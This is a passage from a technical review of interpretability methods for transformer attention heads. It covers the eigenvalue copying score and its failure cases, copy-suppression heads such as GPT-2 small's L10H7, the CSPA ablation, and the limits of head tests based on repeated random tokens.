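The scale of a direct effect is also uncertain. GPT-2 small applies its final layer norm to the whole residual stream, so a dot product between one head's output and an unembedding vector isn't on quite the same scale as the model's real logits. The researchers noted this, but found that attempts to correct for it were complicated and gave similar results.

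Early heads are harder to interpret because many later layers can still change the meaning of what they write. The unembedding assigns a logit effect to any vector, including one that matters only as input to later layers. Lan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numbers and months. They propose that L7H11 carries information about recent items to the final position, and that the MLP block in layer 9 is mainly responsible for computing the next item. They also applied the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer to find where the model's top prediction changes from the last item to the next one. If an earlier head moves "April" to the final position, its direct effect may raise the logit of "April", even though later layers use that information to predict "May".

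## The eigenvalue score computed from a head's weights

The eigenvalue score is computed from a head's weights alone, unlike the copying scores described so far, which all depend on the test input and in some cases also on where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues introduced it to summarise how a head would affect the logits, across every token it could attend to.

### A table of every token's effect on every logit

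In a model without MLP blocks, a researcher can multiply the embedding, a head's OV circuit and the unembedding into a single matrix:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so the matrices in the product M apply from right to left. W_E turns a token into its embedding, W_OV (the product W_O W_V) turns the embedding into the head's output, and W_U turns that output into logits. M has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Column i lists how much each logit changes when the head gives all its attention to token i. With an attention weight of 0.5, the changes are half as large.

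Here is an invented head with a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Change in the logit of | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" | Attending to "cats" | Attending to "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "dog" | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| "cats" | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| "dogs" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own logit, and here every one equals 3. The head copies, but it also raises the logit of the other noun with the same grammatical number and lowers the logits of the two nouns with the opposite number.

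With a real vocabulary, M is far too large to read in full. Elhage and colleagues thought copying should be unusually easy to summarise, because a head that copies maps a vector to itself.

### Why positive eigenvalues suggest copying

An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens, v, that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Attending to this combination raises its logits if λ is positive and lowers them if λ is negative.

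In the example, the combination "cat" + "dog" − "cats" − "dogs" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. It describes how the head copies grammatical number. The other three eigenvalues are all 2 and belong to combinations such as "cat" − "dog", which describe how the head copies individual nouns. The eigenvalue score adds up the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their absolute values:

eigenvalue score = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

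This gives (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 12 = 1, the highest possible score. A head that did the exact opposite would score −1.

Eigenvalues can also be complex, which represents a rotation combined with a rescaling. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but increase the denominator. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the same formula to a one-layer model with two heads and reports a pair of about 2.3 ± 1.6i in one QK circuit. The pair adds 4.6 to the numerator and 5.6 to the denominator, so by itself it would score 0.82.

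The same paper calls the score the "fraction of positive eigenvalues", which is misleading. It reports a value of −0.65 for one QK circuit, and a fraction can't be negative. The score also weights eigenvalues by size instead of counting them, so eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 give 7/13 = 0.54, although three of the four are negative.

The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The numerator is therefore the sum of each token's effect on its own logit, and the score is positive exactly when the average token raises its own logit. This average weights all tokens equally, even those that are rare in real text.

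### A matrix only as wide as the head

Computing M's eigenvalues doesn't require building M. M is the product of a tall matrix, A = W_U W_O, and a wide one, B = W_V W_E. The reversed product, BA, has the same nonzero eigenvalues, but only as many rows and columns as the head has internal dimensions. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, BA is 64 × 64, while M has about 50,000 rows and columns.

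AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If ABv = λv, multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, with eigenvector Bv. All the remaining eigenvalues of M are zero and add nothing to either sum. In full, the small matrix is

BA = W_V (W_E W_U) W_O

The part in brackets is the same for every head, so a program has to compute it only once per model.

Leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices gives W_V W_O, whose eigenvalues describe W_OV instead of M. Researchers call both matrices the OV circuit, but the eigenvalues of W_OV show whether a head preserves directions in the residual stream, not whether it copies tokens. An idealised head that passed embeddings along unchanged would have M = W_U W_E. According to Elhage and colleagues, this product tends to represent which token often follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The head would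 therefore promote "Obama" when it attended to "Barack".

The small matrix also makes it easier to estimate the score expected by chance. Elhage and colleagues expected a random matrix to have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, many of them complex, and they found roughly this pattern in their randomly initialised OV circuits. For a 64 × 64 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1, the sum of the eigenvalues has a standard deviation of 8, while their absolute values add up to about 340. Chance scores therefore mostly fall within 0.05 of zero.

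This range may be too narrow for a trained model. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings of larger models are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. If a few directions dominate the embeddings, a few eigenvalues dominate the score, which then varies more by chance. In the extreme case, a head with a single internal dimension has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so it can only score 1 or −1. A fairer baseline would keep the trained embedding and unembedding and randomise only the head's weights.

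### Copying heads in one-layer and two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues computed the score for the 12 heads of a one-layer model and concluded that 10 were "significantly copying". Reading the largest entries of the matrices gave the same impression. When one of these heads attends to a token, it raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Its QK circuit attends to a token only from positions where that token could plausibly come next.

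In a two-layer model, they computed a second score for each second-layer head, this time from its QK circuit. An induction head has to match the current token with the mark that a previous-token head left at an earlier position. The relevant matrix is

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV′ W_E

where W_QK combines the head's query and key weights and W_OV′ belongs to the previous-token head. Each entry gives the amount by which one current token raises the attention score of a position with a given preceding token. Positive eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to match themselves. On a plot of this QK score against the OV score, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are highest.

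Elhage and colleagues considered whether this result was circular. They had first noticed these heads because their key weights interacted unusually strongly with a previous-token head, and the QK score measures the same interaction. They answered that a strong interaction need not be positive, and that nothing in the selection favoured positive OV eigenvalues. This is a good answer because the measure they used to find the heads was a matrix norm, which ignores sign. Reversing the sign of a head's key weights would leave the norm unchanged but make every positive QK eigenvalue negative.

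After publication, the team discovered a bug in their measure of this interaction. To save time, their code reordered a matrix product, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The code therefore measured how much an induction head builds its query from the subspace that the previous-token head moves information into. An induction head should do exactly this, so the selection was closer to their hypothesis than they had intended. But the faulty measure still ignored sign, so their answer to the charge of circularity holds. The corrected plot showed that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

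They were less sure that the score was the right definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy gender, plurality or tense from nearby words without copying the exact tokens. The score doesn't distinguish these from heads that copy tokens. If the invented head above copied only grammatical number, every entry in the table would be 1 or −1, and the eigenvalues would be 4, 0, 0 and 0. The score would still be 1, although attending to "cat" would raise the logits of "dog" and "cat" equally.

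Another case arises when the tokenizer splits a word. The word "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". In effect they copy the name, but the entry of M responsible for this is off the diagonal, so it doesn't count towards the trace.

### Matrices that fool the score

Elhage and colleagues also warned that positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix is "copying on average", so some tokens may still lower their own logits. The invented matrices below illustrate this and several other problems. Semicolons separate the rows, and each column belongs to one attended token.

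The matrix (1, 5; 0, 1) has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so it scores 1. But attending to token 2 raises token 1's logit by 5 and token 2's by 1. If the two logits start out equal, full attention to token 2 cuts token 2's probability from 50% to 1.8%. Changing the 5 to 500 would not change the score, because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries.

A head whose M is the identity matrix multiplied by 0.001 also scores 1, but its full attention to a token raises that token's probability only from 50% to 50.025%. The score divides out the overall size of M, so it can't distinguish this head from one whose M is a thousand times larger.

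The matrix (2, 3; 3, 2) has eigenvalues 5 and −1 and scores 4/6 = 0.67. Attending to either token raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 3, so the attended token's probability falls from 50% to 27%. The eigenvalue of 5 is for the combination "token 1 + token 2", where the head raises both logits equally, which doesn't change the probabilities.

Centring removes this last error. Subtracting the mean of each column gives (−0.5, 0.5; 0.5, −0.5), with eigenvalues 0 and −1 and a score of −1. For a real model, it's enough to subtract the average unembedding vector from every token's unembedding vector before computing the small matrix.

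Centring also corrects the score of (1, 5; 0, 1) to −1, but this works partly because there are only two tokens. A centred two-token matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so it must score 1 or −1 unless that eigenvalue is also zero. The last matrix in the table has three tokens and is already centred. It scores 1, although attending to token 3 raises token 1 by 5, raises token 3 by only 2 and lowers token 2 by 7.

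| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Score | Score after centring | Tokens that raise their own logit most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5; 0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 of 2 |
| (0.001, 0; 0, 0.001) | 0.001, 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| (2, 3; 3, 2) | 5, −1 | 0.67 | −1 | 0 of 2 |
| (5, 4; −2, −1) | 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| (2, −1, 5; −1, 2, −7; −1, −1, 2) | 3, 3, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

The fourth matrix is an example of the case Elhage and colleagues warned about. All its eigenvalues are positive, yet attending to token 2 lowers token 2's own logit.

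The last column follows one of the alternatives they considered, which measures how often a token's own logit is the one it raises most, or among the few it raises most. They also looked at the diagonal entries, which were mostly positive in their models. They didn't think any of these measures was fully robust, but they kept the eigenvalue score because it agreed with the others and with manual inspection.

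The two alternative measures make up for different weaknesses of the eigenvalue score. The proportion of tokens that raise their own logit most is below 100% for every matrix in the table except the scaled identity matrix, and the average diagonal entry shows that that matrix does almost nothing. Both measures take little compute. Each diagonal entry of M is the dot product of two vectors whose length is the head dimension, and a sample of a few thousand columns is enough to estimate the proportion. It therefore makes sense to report both measures, after centring, alongside the eigenvalue score.

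### What changes in larger models

M describes a head that reads a token's raw embedding. In a model with MLP blocks, only first-layer heads do this, because the first MLP block adds its output to the residual stream before any later head reads it.

Suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unembedding is the identity matrix, and a head's OV circuit swaps the two components. Then M is (0, 1; 1, 0), which has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the head's score is 0. But if the first MLP block has already swapped the components, the head swaps them back and copies perfectly in the running model. Its score is still 0 because the formula uses the raw embeddings.

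*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, therefore replaces the raw embedding with an effective embedding, the output of the first MLP block for each token:

M = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

The MLP block is nonlinear, but its outputs for all the tokens form a fixed table, which can also replace W_E in the small matrix. The name-mover copy score and the similar score that Lan and colleagues use for number sequences also begin after the first MLP block. The effective embedding is still an approximation, because it leaves out what the first layer's heads and all later layers before the head being scored add to the stream.

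Layer normalisation also complicates the score. Before a head reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the mean from each position's vector, divides it by its standard deviation, multiplies it by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division multiplies each column of M by a different positive number, which can change the sign of the score even though every entry keeps its sign. For example, multiplying the second column of (5, 4; −2, −1) by ten lowers the score from 1 to −0.46.

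For heads in the first layer, normalising every embedding in advance avoids this problem. In later layers, the divisor depends on the rest of the text, so no fixed M is exactly right. The final layer norm matters less for the score, because it rescales all of a head's logit changes at a position by the same factor.

Later heads also read information that earlier layers have moved in from other positions. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) gives an example of how much the input can matter. Bhargav and Gu trained a three-layer model with MLP blocks to continue sequences of 40-number vectors, where each vector is a constant multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The first layer's OV matrices didn't look like copying matrices when plotted. But the components of real residual-stream vectors before and after applying the OV circuit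 had a nearly linear relationship, with an R² of 0.83, compared with only about 0.60 for random vectors. The heads came closer to copying the vectors they receive than arbitrary ones, and a score computed only from weights can't capture that difference.

### Agreement with scores measured on activations

Olsson and colleagues report that the eigenvalue score correlates well with their copying evaluator, but they tested this only in small models without MLP blocks and give no coefficient in the text. The correlation is therefore unchecked in large models, where weights are hardest to analyse and the evaluator is most needed.

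The two scores can correlate well and still disagree on individual heads. A head that has nothing to do with copying should get an eigenvalue score near 0, but the evaluator scores it close to −1, so a threshold for one score can't be used for the other. The invented head that copies only grammatical number has an eigenvalue score of 1. When it attends to "cat", it raises "cat" and "dog" equally, so the attended token's share of the increase is one half, and the evaluator scores the head 0.

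Bhargav and Gu provide some further evidence, although their small numerical model doesn't process text. The heads in its last layer had negative eigenvalue scores, and their measured outputs pointed away from the correct next vector, so the weights and activations indicated the same direction of effect.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) tests a different score in a much larger language model, Llama-3.1 8B. It estimates from the weights how strongly each head carries out various operations, and compares the estimates with the heads' actual outputs. For copying, the correlation was 0.76 when each head could attend only to the token itself and 0.73 when it could also use the context. For copying names, it was 0.95 in both conditions. Weights can therefore predict copying fairly well in a model of this size, but the estimate for any one head could be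 well off, since a correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation between heads. For some other operations, such as completing a compound word, the correlation was lower with context, which suggests that some heads change what they do depending on the text.

*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting false statements in answers based on retrieved documents, replaces the eigenvalue score with an approximation. The paper argues that finding eigenvalues requires too much computation for large models, but it considers only the full matrix, not the small one with the same nonzero eigenvalues. The approximation combines a ranking of heads by the absolute value of the trace with a ranking based on the Gershgorin circle theorem. Under this theorem, each eigenvalue is no farther from some diagonal entry than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. With 50,000 tokens,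 this sum is about 500 even if those entries average only 0.01 in absolute value, so the theorem will often give little information about whether the eigenvalues are positive.

In Llama2-7B, the resulting score correlated at 0.41 and 0.46 with two measures of how heads' use of the retrieved text relates to false statements. Neither measure tests whether the heads copy. Taking the absolute value of the trace also removes its sign, so a head that strongly lowers the logit of every token it attends to could rank as high as one that copies.

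## Heads that suppress what they attend to

Some heads lower the logit of the token they attend to, but in a plot of attention weights they can look the same as heads that copy. The best-studied example is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name-mover heads in the name-predicting circuit. *Copy Suppression* describes what this head does on ordinary web text and measures how much of the head's effect that description accounts for.

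### Copy suppression step by step

The paper's main example is the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression has three steps:

1. Prior copying: earlier parts of the model predict that a word from the context will come next, in this case "love".
2. Attention: at "and", the head detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends to the earlier "love".
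3. Suppression: the head's output lowers the logit of "love".

Suppose "love" has a logit of 3 before the head acts, "war" has a logit of 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then gives "war" a probability of 27%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the probability of "war" rises to 73%. The head can do this without any information about the proverb, because lowering the logit of a wrong candidate leaves more probability for the right one. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit for repeating "Adobe", which helps the model predict "passwords".

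A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, and an induction head matches the current token against these records. A copy-suppression head instead matches the token the model is about to predict against the context tokens themselves. In the proverb, "and" does not occur earlier, so an induction head would have nothing to match.

### How the three labels overlap

Researchers have given heads of this kind three names, each tied to a different test.

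| Label | What the head does | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppression head | Attends to a context token that the model is about to predict and lowers its logit | Ordinary text and weights |
| Anti-induction head | Attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and lowers its logit | Repeated random tokens |
| Negative name-mover head | Attends to a name, mainly the correct one, and lowers its logit | Indirect-object sentences |

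A single head can earn all three labels. On the sequence "a b c a b c", induction heads respond to the second "a" by raising the logit of "b". A copy-suppression head in a later layer then attends to the earlier "b" and lowers its logit. Induction heads attend to that same position, but the copy-suppression head gets there without matching any prefixes itself. Another head might get there by using the information that previous-token heads store at each position about the token before it. The behavioural test for anti-induction can't distinguish between the two heads.

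In the indirect-object task, the name-mover heads supply the prediction to be suppressed. Replacing the input that L10H7 and L11H10 receive from the name movers with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names made both heads attend almost equally to the two names in the original sentence. The average difference in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Their preference for attending to the correct name therefore depends on the name movers. Ablating the name movers also weakens the suppression, which is one source of self-repair.

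Why models develop such heads is less clear. *Interpretability in the Wild* speculates that negative name movers help the model hedge, which avoids a high loss when a confident prediction is wrong. In line with this, *Copy Suppression* reports that removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. But the head may have formed for another reason, such as to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier heads. It may also correct a side effect of GPT-2's use of the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which pushes the model towards predicting the current token again. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Copy Suppression* also reports weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

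### What L10H7's weights show

To study what the head writes, the researchers computed its token-to-token OV matrix using effective embeddings. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the rate expected by chance is 0.02%. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

Another matrix describes where the head attends. Each row represents a token that the model is predicting, and each column a token in the context. The largest entry was on the diagonal in 95.72% of rows, so when the model predicts "love", the head attends to "love" more than to any other token.

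GPT-2 small uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this result could also come from a head that matches identical tokens. To check, the researchers replaced the predicted token's unembedding vector with its effective embedding, which represents a token that is present rather than predicted. L10H7 then matched tokens much less reliably, while L3H0, a duplicate-token head, matched them better.

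The OV result held up reasonably well on real text from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. In 78.24% of the pairs of positions where L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier token, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

In 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens that fell most but was not first. In 90% of those cases, the token that fell most was a related form of the attended token. For example, the head might attend to "prisons" and lower "prison" most. The researchers suggest that the head suppresses a token together with its related forms. If so, a score that checks only the attended token misses part of the suppression.

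The attention result is harder to extend to real text. The researchers examined the two tokens that received the most attention in each of the 5% of completions where L10H7 helped most. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21. It fell by a median of 0.09 when the researchers kept only the part of the head's key input along the token's effective embedding. Keeping only the part of the query along the attended token's unembedding direction also cut attention substantially in many cases, so some other part of the query matters. The researchers don't know what that part represents.

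### An ablation that keeps only the suppression

Ordinary ablation removes everything a head does. The copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) removes everything except the proposed mechanism. If the model's predictions barely change, the mechanism accounts for most of the head's effect. For each position, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the head's output into one vector per context token, each already multiplied by its attention weight.
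2. Estimate what the model is predicting at this stage by applying the unembedding to the residual stream, a technique called the logit lens.
3. Keep the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly, and replace the others with their averages.
4. Project each remaining vector onto the unembedding vector of its own token, and keep the result only if it is negative.
5. Compare the model's output probabilities with the original ones.

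In the proverb, the ablation keeps the vector from "love" because the model strongly predicts "love" at "and". Suppose this vector is (−3, 2) and the unembedding vector for "love" points along the first axis. The projection keeps (−3, 0), which lowers the logit for "love", and discards the rest. If the vector were (3, 2), the ablation would discard all of it, because (3, 0) would raise that logit.

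The comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The researchers averaged it over OpenWebText and did the same for a mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − (average divergence under CSPA) / (average divergence under mean ablation)

For L10H7, this gives 76.9%. If mean ablation caused an average divergence of 0.0100, for example, CSPA would cause an average divergence of 0.0023. The figure doesn't mean that the head performs copy suppression on 76.9% of tokens. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so the unexplained 23.1% corresponds to logit errors almost half as large as those from removing the head's direct effect.

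The result also depends on what the ablation removes and how the researchers measure the damage.

| What the ablation keeps | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Output from strongly predicted tokens only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Negative projections only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions (CSPA) | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions (CSPA) | Net change in loss | 82% |
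| Both restrictions (CSPA) | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the attended token's unembedding direction | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and learned adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

Restricting the output to a single direction loses far more of the head's effect than dropping the weakly predicted tokens does. This may be partly because the head also tends to suppress related forms, and a projection onto "prisons" captures only some of the effect on "prison".

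The two loss measures differ so much because L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many completions as it lowers it. These changes cancel in the net figure but not in the absolute one. The absolute measure also counts cases where the correct token has a very low probability. In those cases, the head can change the loss noticeably while hardly changing the distribution, and CSPA doesn't preserve such effects. CSPA does better where the head matters most, explaining 88.1% of the effect measured by KL divergence in the 1% of completions where mean ablation changed the predictions most.

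The last two rows of the table report a stricter test of the attention mechanism. CSPA uses the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test whether the proposed mechanism can produce them. Recomputing the attention scores using only the unembedding direction of each context token lowered the effect explained to 25%. Adding the directions of related tokens and a learned scale and offset for each vocabulary token raised it to 61%. The evidence for what L10H7 writes is therefore stronger than the evidence for what determines where it attends.

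L10H7 also had the highest CSPA value of any head in the last three layers, but the researchers report that the two restrictions recovered more than 50% for many other heads. A head that only copies should get a value near zero, because the projection discards everything that raises the attended token. The method therefore seems less specific to copy suppression than one would conclude from L10H7's value alone.

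### Task-specific heads that do something more general

*Copy Suppression* also compares two behavioural scores across several model families. One measures how strongly a head suppresses the correct continuation on repeated random tokens, and the other how strongly it suppresses the correct name in the indirect-object task. The scores correlated strongly among heads where both were positive, and L10H7 ranked first on both among GPT-2 small's heads. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and leaving out heads with a negative score on either test may make the relationship look closer than it is.

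Random tokens contain no names, grammar or recipients, so a head that suppresses on both tests is unlikely to have a function limited to indirect objects. The researchers conclude that a component can appear to run a task-specific algorithm while doing something more general. The name "negative name mover" is accurate for L10H7 on one set of sentences but misleading as a description of the head overall.

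*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case. Each prompt contains a false statement followed by the same sentence left unfinished, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Ortu and colleagues had earlier found that multiplying certain heads' attention to the false answer made models give the true answer more often. They interpreted these heads, which included L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small, as suppressing false statements. In the replication, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts normally and to 5,274 with this attention multiplied by ten.

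To test whether the heads respond to falsehood or simply to repetition, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one. A head that suppresses only falsehoods should not affect accuracy on these prompts. But GPT-2 small's accuracy fell below 90% when attention was multiplied by five and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at ten, and its wrong answers were usually "the" or "also".

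This supports general copy suppression, although multiplying attention by ten puts the heads well outside their normal range. A further split of the GPT-2 prompts also supports this explanation. With the attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject of the sentence contained it, but only 23% of the time when it didn't. The heads apparently remove the false answer rather than retrieve the fact, and the model then often copies the true answer from elsewhere in the prompt.

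However, a general head may not affect all prompts equally. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had large effects for one category of answer and almost none for another. L24H5 favoured the false answer when the answers were locations and the true answer when they were languages. Its average effect on the logit difference between the two answers was 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Averaging over mixed prompts could completely hide a head like this.

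### Turning the ablation into a score

Tigges and colleagues used CSPA to follow copy-suppression heads through the training of Pythia models. They applied the effect-explained formula to individual heads and called the result the CSPA score. As with name movers, they first selected heads by their direct effect on the indirect-object task and then applied a threshold of 10%.

This threshold alone would identify few heads reliably, because many other heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small reach 50%. The initial selection also includes name movers, and a head could pass both the CSPA threshold and the name-copying threshold. In such cases, the sign of the head's effect on the attended name would show whether the head copies or suppresses it.

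In these models, copy-suppression heads emerged at roughly the same stage of training as name movers, after several billion tokens, though at different speeds and strengths. Together, the two groups accounted for more than 70% of the heads' total direct effect on the task.

The Pythia heads also had the opposite effect on the task from their counterparts in GPT-2 small. L10H7 in GPT-2 small hurts performance by lowering the prediction of the correct name. In Pythia, both names are already strongly predicted when the copy-suppression heads act, and the heads lower the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. A search for heads that hurt performance would miss the Pythia heads, even though their function is the same.

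### Whether prefix matching is enough

Crosbie and Shutova select induction heads by prefix matching alone, as do Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) for Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. Both papers base this choice on work by Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), who scored all 4,608 heads of Meta's OPT-66B in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*.

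According to Doan and colleagues, total copying capacity in that study fell almost linearly as heads were removed in ascending order of copying score. This suggests that copying is spread over nearly all heads, because removing the lowest-scoring ones would have made little difference at first if a few specialised heads did most of the copying. If copying is that widespread, a high copying score is weak evidence that a head performs induction.

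The copying score is still useful as a second check, though this is a reason not to use it alone. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, of which 800 copy and 30 have high prefix-matching scores. If three of those 30 are anti-induction heads, selecting by copying alone gives 800 heads, and selecting by prefix matching alone gives 30, three of them wrong. Requiring both removes those three and leaves the 27 induction heads. Bansal and colleagues computed both scores and found only a small set of heads that did well on both.

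Selecting heads by prefix matching alone is easier to justify in experiments on groups of heads. If most heads copy, most heads that attend to a match probably copy it too, and a few exceptions won't change the overall result much. Ablating an anti-induction head along with the induction heads would tend to raise the logits that the other ablations lower, so the experiment would be more likely to understate the group's contribution than to produce a false one.

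Crosbie and Shutova also blocked the selected heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. This damaged performance about as much as ablating the heads, which is good evidence that the attention pattern matters for the group. It doesn't establish what each head does, since the same block would also disable an anti-induction head.

The score in Doan and colleagues is a clear example of this ambiguity. They first define it as attention to tokens identical to the one that comes next. That definition fits induction heads, but it fits copy-suppression heads equally well, because they attend to whatever token the model is about to predict. They then describe their calculation as attention to a token's own previous occurrence, which would be a duplicate-token score. They probably meant the first definition.

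There is little evidence on how common anti-induction heads are in large models. *Copy Suppression* describes negative heads as rare because most heads copy, but gives no count. In GPT-2 Medium, its attention test picked out two heads most clearly. Both were among the three heads that most strongly opposed the correct answer in the indirect-object task. Campregher and colleagues focused on three suppressing heads among the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B, but didn't set out to count every suppressing head.

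Even if anti-induction heads are rare overall, they may be common among the heads that a prefix-matching score selects. Crosbie and Shutova ablated the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B, which is about ten. In a model of that size, three anti-induction heads that attended strongly to matches could make up almost a third of the selection. Researchers can check whether each head promotes or suppresses the token it attends to by using its output from the same run on repeated random tokens that produces the prefix-matching score.

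## What repeated random tokens reveal and miss

Most of the scores described so far are measured on repeated random tokens, which rarely appear in ordinary use. Researchers use these scores to make claims about ordinary text. Those claims can be wrong because a head may score low on random tokens and still perform a kind of induction on prose, or score high and do something different on prose.

### Why the tokens are random

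In ordinary text, a head could get a high prefix-matching score without matching prefixes. Suppose a story mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A head that attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" may have found the earlier "Harry", or it may attend from any first name to any earlier surname. The copying heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models work in the second way.

If a researcher draws tokens independently at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeats the sequence, a model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of guessing each token in the first copy. As Li and colleagues point out, a model can't predict a token's first occurrence but can predict the second by looking back. Once it has detected the repetition, it can be almost certain of each token in the second copy.

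Repeated random tokens are also a fair test of induction heads, because the rule these heads follow doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Olsson and colleagues stress that the heads don't store a table of which token follows which, so they can work on sequences unlike anything in the training data.

A head can still score well using position alone, because with two copies of an N-token block, the target is always exactly N − 1 positions back. A head that attended 49 positions back regardless of content would get a perfect score on a block of 50. Few heads are likely to be that precise, but a broad preference for tokens at about that distance would raise the score a little. Varying the block length, or putting a random number of other tokens between the copies, removes this positional clue.

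### Heads that the test misses

Random sequences have no meaning, so a head that matches words by meaning has nothing to match. A head that could match "physician" to an earlier "doctor", but never a token to an earlier copy of itself, would have a prefix-matching score close to zero.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that respond to relations between words. They studied InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads. When such a head attends to "pen", for example, it might raise the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. Their score, the relation index, has three steps:

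1. Keep only cases where the head gives the first word of the pair at least about 2.2 times as much attention as any other token.
2. Turn the output of the head's OV circuit into probabilities, take those of the tokens already in the text, subtract their mean and set negative values to zero.
3. Divide the related word's value by the total.

If four earlier tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, their mean is 0.04. Step 2 therefore leaves 0.04 for the second token and 0.01 for the third. If the second token is the related word, the index is 0.8.

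Some heads reached an index close to 0.3 for the link between a verb and its subject or object. When Ren and colleagues replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, the tenth token of the text, the index stayed below 0.1. They also tested seven relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for", and found that 5 to 15 heads represented each one.

As written, the formula applies the OV circuit to the current token instead of the attended one. If the code does the same, the index doesn't measure what the head writes when it attends to "pen". For the relations between entities, Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a capital letter and removed the most frequent function words, so the input was fairly different from natural text.

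The name "semantic induction head" can also mislead. The relation index does not require a head to match the current token with an earlier one, and in this respect these heads resemble successor heads. Some of them may be unrelated to induction as the behavioural test defines it, in which case a low prefix-matching score would be correct.

Multi-token words cause a clearer false negative. If the next word has three tokens, a head that copies whole words may attend to the last of them, at j + 3, but the prefix-matching score doesn't measure attention there. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) therefore scores attention to the last token separately, and finds a few heads in each model that seem to copy both single tokens and whole words.

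False negatives matter most when a researcher uses the test to rule out induction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concludes that they aren't induction heads. The paper counts a head as an induction head if it scores in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads meet this criterion. The result is good evidence that the opinion heads don't specialise in copying literal repeats, but some of them might still match a user's opinion to a later paraphrase of it.

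The cutoff's strictness also depends on the model. About 51 heads are in the top 5% on each score, however many perform induction. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance.

### Matches on one token and on several

In a repeated block, almost every match spans several tokens in a row, so heads that need a long match look the same as heads that need only one matching token.

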